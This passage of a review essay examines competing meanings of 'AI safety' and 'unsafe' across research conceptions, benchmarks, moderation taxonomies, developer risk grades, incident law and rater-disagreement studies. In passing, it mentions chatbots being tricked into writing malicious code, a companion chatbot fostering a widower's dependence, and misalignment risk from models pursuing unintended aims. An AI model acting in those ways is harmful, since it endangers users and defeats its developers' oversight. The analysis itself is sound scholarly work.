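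Researchers also disagree about whether safety covers deliberate attacks. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) limit "safety" to unintended harm and use "security" for resistance to attackers. They illustrate the difference with ways of protecting a message. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption, but a forger can compute a new one for an altered message, so guarding against forgery takes a secret key. They note that the *International AI Safety Report* uses "safety" more broadly, to include preventing malicious use. If an attacker tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code, Lin and colleagues would call it a security failure, while under the broader usage it is also a safety failure. The disagreement is only about wording when both sides would fix the same weakness in the same way, but Lin and colleagues think the distinction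 matters because accidents and attacks call for different tools and often different experts.

### Every harm, or only catastrophe

Researchers also disagree about how bad a harm must be before preventing it counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This includes work on biased hiring software as well as on chatbots that help terrorists. They contrast it with the Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field wholly or mainly to large-scale disasters from future systems, such as human extinction.

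Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. A group's *manifest* concept is the one its members think they are applying, and its *operative* concept is the one that determines how they apply the word. They think that many AI safety researchers would endorse the Safety Conception if asked, but often work as though the Catastrophic Conception were true. They point out that Wikipedia's article on AI safety defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then describes it as particularly concerned with existential risks. Researchers on bias and privacy often find that others treat their work as marginal to AI safety or outside it.

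The distinction between manifest and operative concepts also applies to raters, whose account of what "unsafe" means may not match how they apply the label. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's evidence about researchers consists largely of definitions and mission statements, which are better evidence of a rival manifest concept than of an operative one. Giving researchers short descriptions of projects and seeing which they accept as AI safety would be better evidence of their operative concept.

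The case for the Catastrophic Conception is based on how much could be lost. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. He worries that people might build autonomous systems that are much more intelligent than they are and have conflicting goals, and so lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. Nobody could correct that mistake afterwards, so the research would have to come first. One could also argue that a field with this single purpose is less likely to drift towards problems just because they are easier to study.

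Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the Safety Conception better explains why existing research belongs together. Most technical work studies present models, and methods for inspecting a model's internal workings are useful against many kinds of harm. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training data. They also argue that the Safety Conception should do more to reduce harm, because researchers who consider only catastrophe must pass over any better project elsewhere, while those who judge every project on its merits will still choose work on catastrophe whenever it would prevent the most harm.

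This is almost true by definition for researchers who judge merits correctly, but real funders may misjudge them. Funders can count how often a model insults people, but they can't easily measure how much a project lowers the chance of extinction, and they may prefer what they can count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also suspect that work on catastrophe would not prove to have more merit than other work. Someone with Ngo's worries would disagree, so the two sides differ partly in what they expect to happen.

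Harding and Kirk-Giannini are also arguing openly about what a term ought to mean, much as Plunkett and Sundell's disputants do without saying so. The answer matters in practice, because they want AI companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams and governments to hear from experts on social harms when discussing AI safety.

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, sees some use in the lack of agreement. He calls AI safety a *boundary object*, something different communities can work on together while sharing only a loose understanding of it. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included protection from discrimination and bias under safety. California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, was mainly about models that might cause mass casualties or great financial damage. A model could therefore be safe under one document and unsafe under the other.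 Yet President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights, labour disruption and biosecurity together, and Wang attributes its breadth to the different communities that shaped it.

The order shows that people can support one text without agreeing on a definition, but not that the lack of a definition helped them cooperate, since each community may simply have got its own paragraph. Wang also describes a drawback. Export controls on computer chips were mostly about competition with China, but they came to count as safety measures too amid talk of an "AI cold war".

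### Outputs, models, systems and deployments

People who agree on a conception of safety may still apply "unsafe" to different things: an output, a model, a system or a deployment. The chatbot's message to the widower is an output. Whether the model that wrote it is unsafe depends on what the model tends to write. The system is the model together with its filters, standing instructions and whatever else the company has built around it. A deployment is that system in use by particular people for a particular purpose. A system with a good filter can be safe even if its model is unsafe, and the same system may be safe when deployed in an office but unsafe when deployed for bereaved people writing alone at night.

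Habli treats safety as a property of a whole system in its context, including the people who rely on it. Khlaaf proposes that developers specify an *operational design domain*, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions under which a system is supposed to work properly. Without one, she argues, evaluating the safety of a general-purpose model is intractable because it has too many uses, each with its own risks. If she is right, the claim that a model is safe is incomplete without a specified use.

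Benchmarks measure safety more narrowly. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks. Testers send a chatbot 12,000 prompts, 1,000 in each of 12 categories such as violent crime, hate and self-harm, and a group of language models judges which replies break the rules. The OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* explains that testers can apply the test to a bare model or to a system with filters, so the same model could get different results.

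MLCommons grades a system "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1 per cent of its replies break the rules. Most of the other grades are relative. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many violations as a reference system, so changing the reference could turn a "Good" into a "Fair" even if the chatbot's replies stayed the same. The test also consists of single exchanges, and MLCommons says in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* that the test leaves out hazards that need a longer context or repeated interaction. The harm that Ruth expects to build up over months of evenings therefore cannot affect the grade.

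Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, found researchers using "AI safety" in at least three senses. Some ask whether text is hateful or otherwise harmful, some ask whether users can trick a model into writing what it should refuse to write, and others ask whether a model with access to tools can be led to commit fraud or leak private information. One careful evaluation in Swahili covered only fraud and leaks, so anyone told only that researchers had evaluated "safety" in Swahili might wrongly assume they had checked for hate speech and self-harm.

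### One category in four taxonomies

Companies and benchmark developers publish taxonomies of the content their tools should catch. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) collects the category definitions from 17 taxonomies, benchmarks and policies. Nearly everyone agrees that self-harm is serious, which makes it a good category to compare, but its definitions cover different texts.

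Two invented texts show the differences. The first is from a short story a chatbot wrote on request: "That winter Maya cut herself most nights. At dinner she told her mother that school was fine." The second is a message from a user: "I've started hurting myself again and I can't tell my mum." OpenAI's moderation tool and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety are filters that developers can add to their products, and Llama Guard is a Meta model that classifies text. The verdicts below are inferences from the written definitions, and the tools' actual results might differ.

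| Taxonomy | What the self-harm category covers | Maya's story | The user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, with separate categories for instructions and for a speaker's own intent | Yes, because it depicts self-harm | Yes, because the speaker says she is doing it |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" intentional self-harm | No | No |
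| Azure AI Content Safety | "Language related to" physical acts intended to injure or kill oneself | Yes | Yes |
| AILuminate | Responses that enable, encourage or endorse suicide, self-injury or disordered eating | No | Not applicable, because it judges only the chatbot's replies |

AILuminate's rules permit the story for two reasons. They allow replies that describe self-harm, and they allow fictional characters to say things that a chatbot must not say directly to a user.

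OpenAI and MLCommons could have the same concept of self-harm, and both could agree that Maya is harming herself. They differ over which texts about self-harm their tools should pick out, and for what reasons. A developer who uses a filter can decide what to do with a flagged text, and might answer the user's message with a helpline number. A benchmark counts failures, and if it counted every sad story as one, a chatbot could improve its grade by refusing to write sad stories.

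Some of AILuminate's other rules make sense for a test that has to give consistent results, though they look odd as an account of harm. Replies about medicine, law, money or elections pass if they contain a disclaimer, and raters must not consider whether the advice is true. So a chatbot that gave a mother a dangerously high dose for her child could pass if it told her to consult a doctor and didn't call the dose safe. It would fail if it gave the correct dose without a disclaimer. Ghosh and colleagues say the taxonomy was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm.

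AILuminate's raters may also treat general information as acceptable if it is common knowledge and the user shows no malicious intent, much as they would excuse a search engine. This resembles the counterfactual account of harm, but chatbots must still avoid giving bomb-making recipes that are already online, and they must not assemble available facts into a plan for a crime. According to its *Robust Assessment Standard*, MLCommons recruited people with psychiatric expertise to label replies about self-harm because average raters might not notice what was wrong with some of them.

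Egal and Taskin also examined what each definition describes. Of the 144 categories they could code reliably, 104 described the model's output, 25 the user's intentions, and 15 the user's state or the effect on the user. None covered a child who mentions that somebody is hurting her. Such coding requires judgment. They call OpenAI's category for a speaker's intent the only part of any filter they audited that addresses a user's own safety. But the self-harm definition in Aegis, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, also includes "expressions of self-harm intent", and they coded it as describing output.

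Egal and Taskin wrote five messages in which a child discloses harm, most of them indirectly, and sent them to six chatbots. In one, a child asking for help with homework mentions violence at home. None of the 30 replies included the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots did recognise the harm when a child reported the abuse of a named friend and asked how to keep it secret. Egal and Taskin conclude that the category missing from the taxonomies has to be named before anyone can measure or improve these responses. Their experiment didn't include a chatbot whose developers had such a category, so it can't show that the category's absence caused the poor replies.

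The same audit covers CAREBench, a child-safety benchmark with a category that comes closer to Ruth's complaint. The category is unhealthy reliance on an AI model, where the model's reply reinforces the dependence or fails to direct the user towards human support. It was written mainly with minors in mind, but apart from the widower's age, it fits the reply he received well. None of AILuminate's 12 categories fits that reply well. A rater using CAREBench would probably agree with Ruth, and a rater using AILuminate would probably agree with Lena, whatever their own views of harm.

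### Why Aegis 2.0 has a third label

Most of these schemes end in two labels, but some texts contain too little information for anyone to choose between them. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the Nvidia dataset in which raters could also choose "Needs Caution". The raters' instructions give the example "Off-course you want to hurt me!", which could be a joke, a line from a play or a cry for help.

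The "Needs Caution" label also lets companies with different standards train filters on the same data. A company that makes a chat assistant for gamers may tolerate dark humour that would be unwelcome in a product for business users. Each company can treat "Needs Caution" as safe or unsafe when it trains a filter, without relabelling the data.

People labelled 29,048 examples. The majority label was "Safe" for 10,196, "Unsafe" for 15,012 and "Needs Caution" for 3,840. If a company treats the "Needs Caution" examples as safe, as the Nvidia researchers did in their own experiments, about 52 per cent of the examples are unsafe. If it treats them as unsafe, the figure rises to about 65 per cent, even though people's labels are the same.

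"Needs Caution" therefore prevents some forced choices, but it also mixes different reasons for hesitating. One rater may choose it because she can't tell whether the speaker is joking. Another may understand the joke and think it slightly too nasty for an office. More context would help the first rater but not the second, whose doubt is about where to set the threshold. A researcher studying disagreement would need to record each rater's reason. Under AILuminate's guidelines, raters should instead assume benign intent when a text is ambiguous, and send it for further review if they still can't decide.

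### What developers mean by a risk grade

Developers usually grade a new model by what it could help someone do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two grades for dangerous capabilities. A model is "High" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented ones. Severe harm means "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The reply to the widower falls so far below this threshold that its effect on him does not affect the grade, even if Ruth is right about it.

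OpenAI rates a model "High" for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because today's chatbots did not exist then, a model could be "High" even if it adds nothing to what its competitors already offer. Someone who compared it with those competitors might call it harmless, while agreeing with OpenAI about what it can do. They would disagree only about the baseline, which works like the default in Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm.

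Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has separate thresholds called CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with only basic technical training, while CB-2 covers novel weapons. A model that gave a chemistry student substantial help with a known nerve agent would probably be "High" for OpenAI and cross CB-1 for Anthropic. The higher thresholds match less closely. OpenAI's "Critical" covers help for experts in developing a highly dangerous novel threat, which resembles CB-2. But a model also counts as "Critical" if, connected to laboratory equipment, it could make a known, regulated biological agent from start to finish without human help. Because that agent isn't novel, this ability wouldn't necessarily take the model past CB-2.

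Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which it publishes with new models, also describe risk from misalignment as "very low" or "low". These labels refer to how likely a model is to do serious damage by pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, which depends partly on its behaviour and on the safeguards around it. "High" and CB-1 refer to what a model can do for someone who misuses it. The same model could therefore be "High" in biology and pose a "very low" risk from misalignment.

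Under OpenAI's framework, a "High" grade means that the company must have sufficient safeguards in place before release, and "Critical" means that it needs safeguards during development as well. In Habli's terms, the grade describes a possible source of harm, and the remaining risk depends on the safeguards, so a "High" grade does not mean that the product is unsafe. Members of the public who read "High" as "likely to hurt me" would misunderstand OpenAI's label, but we could infer little from that mistake about their concept of risk.

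The word "low" doesn't specify a probability, and people may have different thresholds for using it. If a developer rates the risk from one model "very low" and the risk from the next "low", readers need to know what changed in the evidence before they can tell how much the risk has grown.

### Incidents and hazards in law and policy

Governments need to decide which events count as AI incidents. In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defined an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads" to harm. The harms it lists are injury or damage to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.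 An AI *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

Under this definition, the wrong dose that the mother never used would be a hazard, and the neighbour's poisoning would be an incident. Neither classification depends on whether the chatbot was at fault or whether the user could have found the information elsewhere. The widower's case is harder to classify, because it is unclear whether losing touch with a sister counts as damage to a person's health under the definition.

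AILuminate's developers say they follow the OECD in treating hazards as potential sources of harm. But a hazard in their benchmark is a category of text, such as hate or defamation, while the OECD defines an AI hazard as an event. Khlaaf uses the word for a condition that can result in harm, such as a model's tendency to write biased text. Each of these uses is valid, but a count of "hazards" would differ greatly depending on which one was applied.

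The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more narrowly, as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

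If the poisoned neighbour recovered after an afternoon of nausea, the event would be an OECD incident but probably not a serious incident under the Act. The unused dose would not be a serious incident either, because it led to no harm. But the Act's clause on fundamental rights doesn't include the word "serious", so unlawful discrimination by a hiring system could qualify even if each applicant lost very little.

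The two definitions serve different purposes. The OECD wants governments to record and compare events, including near misses they might learn from. In the Act, "serious incident" determines what providers of high-risk systems must report to the authorities, who could not investigate every minor harm. The OECD has a separate term, "serious AI incident", with criteria much closer to the Act's, so its wider definition is hardly evidence that its officials have a wider concept of seriousness.

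A company's lawyer could log the unused dose as a hazard and also decide that the law did not require a report, without changing her mind about what harm is. To find out whether the people who wrote two definitions have different concepts of harm, we could ask each of them to draft the text for the other's purpose. If each wrote much the same rules as the other had, the definitions differed because of their purposes. If an official left discrimination or emotional dependence off every list, whatever its purpose, we would have some reason to think that she didn't count it as harm.

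## How raters apply "harmful" and "unsafe" to AI outputs

People who apply a written definition of "harmful" or "unsafe" often disagree about the same AI reply. Several research teams have measured this by giving many raters identical replies. They have learned a good deal about which raters apply the labels to which replies, but much less about why.

### What counted as "unsafe" in DICES

Most labelling projects use three to five raters per item. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States each rate the same 350 chatbot conversations. The conversations came from an earlier project in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

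The raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply rather than giving a single overall verdict. The questions included whether the reply could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm, incited hatred, spread false theories or promoted a brand. The researchers counted a conversation as unsafe for any rater who answered yes to at least one question. By this rule, 33 per cent of the ratings were "unsafe", just over 60 per cent "safe" and 6 per cent "unsure".

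Two raters could therefore both call a reply unsafe for different reasons, one because they thought it would help somebody make a weapon and the other because they thought it advertised sports shoes. The overall label doesn't show this difference, but the dataset also includes the separate answers, so a researcher can look for it.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation that divided raters. A person suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the person returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70 per cent called it unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 White raters.

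Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to such a remark. But some White raters may simply have missed the reference, as the chatbot apparently did, and thought the tree was a local landmark. They would then have understood the conversation differently, while perhaps having the same concept of harm. Raters also reported whether they were familiar with the topic, so a first check would be to compare only those who said they were.

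### Differences between demographic groups

To estimate how groups differ in general, rather than on one striking conversation, Homan and colleagues combined the 350 conversations with another 990 that people in the United States and India had rated, for a total of 252 raters. They used a multilevel model, which gives each rater and each conversation a separate baseline and estimates what the rater's race, gender, age and education add. Without those baselines, the model would treat one strict woman's 350 answers as 350 independent pieces of evidence that women are strict.

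Neither race nor gender made a clear difference on its own, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to give an answer other than "safe", while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5 per cent less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe. Homan and colleagues also report a strong effect of age, but its direction is unclear because they write in the text that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings and in a caption that they gave fewer "unsafe" ones.

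Letting race interact with the other measured factors improved the model only slightly, raising the share of variation in ratings that it explained from 28.1 to 29.7 per cent. Both figures overstate the role of demographics, because the factors included the round of data collection, which made the largest difference. The first two rounds used the same 990 conversations with mostly different raters, and the third used the other 350.

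A group can also differ from others without being stricter on average. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, propose a *group association index* to detect this:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between its members and everyone else

If alpha is 0.30 among the members of a group and 0.25 between members and outsiders, the index is their ratio, 1.2. An index of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than they agree with outsiders. To test whether a higher value could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times and count how often the resulting random group has an index at least as high.

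Which group of raters agrees most depends on the measure of agreement. Aroyo and colleagues found that, in the 350 conversations, Latine raters agreed with one another most by alpha, but White raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. The two measures can rank groups differently because agreement on a common label counts for less in alpha.

Even a high index would not show that a group has its own concept of harm, because its members might instead recognise the same references, expect the same consequences or be equally strict. Aroyo and colleagues also say more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences of belief from the effects of carelessness and badly designed questions.

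### Experts and the crowd

Google's trust and safety experts, who write guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations, also labelled the 350 conversations. One expert labelled each conversation and a pool of five checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd majority on 34 per cent of the conversations. Of all the conversations, 30 per cent were unsafe only according to the experts, and 4 per cent only according to the crowd majority.

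Part of this gap may come from how the ratings were counted, so it may overstate how much wider the experts' concept of "unsafe" is. If 45 of the 104 raters thought a conversation unsafe, the crowd's label was still "safe", although nearly half of the crowd agreed with the expert. The researchers also chose the sample so that about half of the conversations already had an "unsafe" label from earlier work. In ordinary use, where most conversations are harmless, experts and the public would probably disagree less than 34 per cent of the time.

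Experts are sometimes less strict than crowd raters. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) compares the two groups' ratings of about 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. Five experts trained in Google's safety policies labelled each image safe, unsafe or unsure. About 32 people from a pool of 630, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, rated it from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe). For about a quarter of the images, most experts chose "safe" while the crowd's ratings indicated "unsafe".

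The two groups disagreed most about bias. The crowd objected to many stereotyped images that the experts had passed, but gave a score of zero to many images that the experts considered too violent. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the policies may have gaps. An expert could agree that an image of a secretary is demeaning and still mark it safe because no rule covers it. Asking the experts for two labels, one under the policy and one in their own judgment, could show whether this happens.

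The size of the gap also depends on how researchers combine the ratings. Crowd raters scored how harmful or offensive they found an image and how harmful or offensive they thought other people would find it. Rastogi and colleagues used the higher of the two scores, which makes the crowd look more easily alarmed than either score alone would.

The two questions are more informative when kept apart:

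| Average score, 0 to 4 | Men | Women | White raters | Black raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful to you | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 1.20 |
| Harmful to others | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.35 |

When raters are asked about "others" instead of "you", the gap between Black and White raters falls from 0.43 to 0.20, and the gap between women and men falls from 0.23 to 0.09. People can give different answers about themselves without disagreeing. If a racist image hurts a Black woman but not a White man, both can report this correctly. Raters are judging the same thing only when asked about "others".

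The differences between individual raters are also modest. A randomly chosen Black rater has about a 0.57 chance of finding an image more personally harmful than a randomly chosen White rater does, where 0.5 would mean no difference. But Black raters agreed with one another unusually often, especially those in Generation Z. The group association index was 1.12 for all Black raters and 1.38 for the Generation Z group.

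The experts agreed with one another fairly well. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), which uses the same image data, reports that an average of 4.09 of the five gave an image the same rating. Some of that agreement could be chance, since the average would be about 3.4 if each expert chose between "safe" and "unsafe" by tossing a coin. The agreement also doesn't show that the experts share a concept of harm, because they had all learned the same policy.

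Both studies compare the staff who apply a company's policy with members of the public. Neither has separate groups for developers, professional evaluators and the people a reply affects. The experts in the first study work for a developer and also evaluate its systems, and the crowd judged other people's conversations. To get all three views of the reply to the widower, the company behind the companion chatbot would need to ask the same question of the engineers who trained the model, outside evaluators, and bereaved people who had used the chatbot.

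### Prompts chosen to be borderline

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) wanted to study cases people were likely to disagree on. They started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from completely benign to plainly harmful. In one series about guns, the most benign version is a question about the legal steps for buying one, a middle version is a question about how "private sales" work and whether they are really untraceable, and the most harmful is a request for a guide to smuggling.

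Other models then tagged all 62,612 versions with the actions and effects they might involve and the values at stake. Finally, a search algorithm chose 150 prompts covering many topics, 64 per cent of which had a harm level of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 on the model's scale from 0 to 1.

One hundred Americans rated every prompt from 0 to 100, giving 15,000 ratings. They were told to imagine that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0 on the scale and a question about trafficking children marked 100, and participants were told to use their own values in between. Their average ratings correlated moderately with the model's harm levels (rank correlation 0.59), and participants disagreed more about prompts from the middle and upper part of the range.

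The researchers selected prompts by the harm level a model had assigned, and human raters later disagreed about many of them. This is a sensible way to study disagreement, but not to measure how common it is. Suppose people disagree about half of all borderline prompts and agree about everything else. They will then disagree about 40 per cent of the prompts in a collection that is 80 per cent borderline, but only 1 per cent of the prompts sent to a chatbot if 2 per cent of those are borderline.

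Li and colleagues found that the content of a prompt mattered far more to its rating than who was rating it. The tagged features explained about 27 per cent of the variation in ratings. Prompts that involved harm to children, self-harm or crime got higher ratings. Those tagged for psychological or social harm got lower ratings than prompts with the same remaining features, which doesn't mean that people consider psychological harm harmless. The researchers conclude that people give more weight to immediate and tangible dangers. Ruth's worry about the widower would fall under the lower-rated tags.

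Raters' traits explained about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 7 per cent when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more often gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. As in DICES, race on its own predicted little.

Li and colleagues point out that these figures are small partly for a technical reason. Most of the variation was between prompts, and a trait such as a rater's education is the same across all 150 prompts. It can therefore explain why a rater gives higher ratings throughout, but not why she rates one prompt severely and another leniently.

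This helps distinguish differences in threshold from differences in concept. Someone like Piotr, with a higher threshold than Ruth, should give lower ratings for all kinds of harm. Someone like Lena should give lower ratings only where the possible harm is dependence or something similar. Li and colleagues found that certain traits changed how much weight people gave to certain kinds of content. For example, harm to children raised ratings by different amounts depending on the rater's political affiliation. But these effects were small, and different concepts of harm are not the only possible explanation, since conservatives and liberals may also expect different things to happen to the children.

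The raters had to guess a lot about consequences. One person reading the question about private gun sales may picture a curious student, and another a man legally barred from owning a gun. They may share the same view of harm and still give ratings 50 points apart. The study recorded raters' values, empathy and politics in detail, but asking them who had probably sent the question, and what that person would do with the answer, would have explained more about this kind of difference.

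Li and colleagues also tested whether AI models could predict the ratings. They gave a model 100 of the prompts with their ratings and had it predict the ratings of the other 50. GPT-5 was wrong by 25.6 points on average when it was given the average ratings, and by 19.5 points when it was given the ratings of the particular person it was predicting. Random guesses were wrong by 38.6 points.

The improvement shows that people differ in consistent ways that don't show up in averages. But it could come from learning that a person tends to give high numbers. A simple test would be to predict a person's rating of each new prompt by taking the prompt's average rating and adjusting it by how far that person usually rates above or below average. If this did nearly as well as GPT-5, then GPT-5 would have learned mostly how people use the scale. Only an improvement beyond that would suggest that it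 had learned what a person considers harmful or expects to lead to harm.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether trained specialists disagree less than members of the public, using three certified psychiatrists, called A, B and C. They wrote messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and drinking, and collected 360 replies from four chatbots. After 90 minutes of practice and discussion, each psychiatrist rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which chatbot had written it.

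The researchers measured agreement mainly with the *intraclass correlation*, which here estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between the raters or chance. Researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor, and all eight factors fell between 0.087 and 0.295. The table shows five of them with each psychiatrist's average rating. A 5 is the best score on every factor, so for the two harm factors it means no foreseeable harm.

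| Factor | A | B | C | Intraclass correlation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

The negative alpha of −0.203 is for how clearly the chatbot explained its limits, not for harm. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this factor, and almost always gave a 2 when A gave a 4. Jafari and colleagues say that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low, but this doesn't mean that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders. If one rater gave ten replies a 4 and another gave the same ten replies a 2, alpha would be −0.9, although neither had ranked any reply above another. The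 psychiatrists differed mainly in how strictly they scored. The intraclass correlation for this factor was slightly positive, so to the small extent that they distinguished between replies, they tended to favour the same ones.

The low agreement about harm also needs careful interpretation, because most harm ratings were near the top of the scale, which left little variation between replies for the psychiatrists to agree about. In one passage Jafari and colleagues take C's high harm scores to mean that C saw the most harm, but in their own rubric higher scores mean less harm, so C saw the least and B the most. C thought the replies were cold and poor at explaining their limits, but hardly dangerous.

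Raters disagreed more about the gravest subjects. Ratings differed from each reply's average by a mean of 0.598 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The mean for hallucinations was slightly higher still, at 0.602, although the researchers put suicide and self-harm first. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but amounts to about a seventh of a point.

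### Different values or different predictions

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist after the ratings and identified three approaches to judging the replies. Psychiatrist A put safety first and passed most replies that avoided active harm. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether a reply would lead the person to seek help. Psychiatrist C emphasised culture and context, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot said outright that it was an AI and not a professional. They conclude that the disagreement is normative (the psychiatrists have different views of what a good reply should do) and that further measurement or discussion could not resolve it.

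The boundary ratings are their best evidence. Raters A and C could read the same reply, agree that it recommended a doctor and never mentioned being an AI, and still give it a 4 and a 2. Rater A thought suggesting professional help was enough, while Rater C wanted an explicit reminder. Discussion could have produced a common rule, but one rater would have had to give up a defensible standard.

For harm, the interviews fit another explanation at least as well, which is that raters make different predictions about the people receiving the replies. B worried that a safe but cold reply might make someone close the chat and not try again. A worried that reassurance might delay treatment for years. Both predictions could be wrong. B also said that raters have to imagine who is receiving the reply, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Two psychiatrists who picture different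 patients can give different ratings even if they share the same values and concept of harm. C's standard for disclaimers may be partly a prediction too, because C defended it by saying that nobody knows how isolated a user is or whom they might consult.

In response to the idea of further discussion, Jafari and colleagues say there may be no correct answer to find, and quote B's remark that no blood test exists for a good response. But there may be a correct answer that nobody has found yet. For example, a study could test whether a cold reply puts people off seeking help, even if a psychiatrist can't tell from reading a single message.

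To help separate the explanations, the researchers could have described a particular patient and asked, "Out of 100 people like this who receive this reply, how many will contact a doctor or crisis line within a week?" They could then have given all three psychiatrists the same figure and asked them to rate the reply again. Suppose A had expected 40 people to seek help and B had expected 10. If their harm ratings converged once both were told to assume 25, they had disagreed about the reply's effect. If the ratings still differed, the cause would more likely be a difference in values, thresholds or concepts.

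A similar question would work for boundaries. C could be told to assume that reminding people they are talking to an AI makes no difference to what they do next. If C still gave a 2 to replies without the reminder, C's standard would not depend on whether the reminder changes what people do. C might think that a chatbot should be honest with people about what it is, or might be reading the rubric strictly, since it describes a 2 as "No disclaimer".

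Three qualified psychiatrists who used the same rubric and attended a shared training session disagreed too much for their ratings to serve as a single correct answer. Jafari and colleagues call this result an existence proof and say that others need to replicate it. A sample of three can establish that such disagreement is possible, but not how often psychiatrists disagree this much or how many of them put safety first.

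The study also cannot show that the orientations caused the ratings, because only one psychiatrist held each orientation. A also had the least clinical experience and B the most, and either might have been a lenient or severe marker in any task. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the consistency of their ratings over time is unknown. A stronger study would recruit several psychiatrists of each orientation, record their views before they saw any replies, and have them rate some of the replies twice.

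## Vignette experiments that vary the cause

The three psychiatrists may have rated the same reply differently because each pictured a different patient. Similarly, readers of a short news report about an AI incident often have to guess why the model acted as it did. Researchers can test whether such guesses explain a disagreement about labels by using a *vignette*, a short written case whose details they control. They write several versions that keep the behaviour and the damage the same and change only the stated cause, then randomly assign each participant one version.

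Suppose that 70 per cent of the public and 30 per cent of developers call a model unsafe when the text gives no cause. In both groups, the figure is 90 per cent when the text says that training made the model careless, and 10 per cent when it says that a technician gave the model the wrong instructions. The original gap of 40 points probably came from different guesses about the cause. But if 60 per cent of the public still called the model unsafe after reading about the technician, those guesses would not fully explain the gap. The public might have a different concept of "unsafe" or a different threshold for using the word, or might not believe the story about the technician.

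### Carlos and Judy

The best-known experiments of this kind come from psychiatry. DSM-IV, the fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, gave two conflicting definitions of conduct disorder, a diagnosis for young people who do things like fight, steal and play truant. The criteria required at least three of 15 such behaviours, along with trouble at school or with other people, and did not mention the cause. The accompanying text limited the diagnosis to behaviour caused by a dysfunction within the individual and not simply a reaction to his surroundings. A boy who joined a gang for protection could therefore meet the criteria but be excluded by the text.

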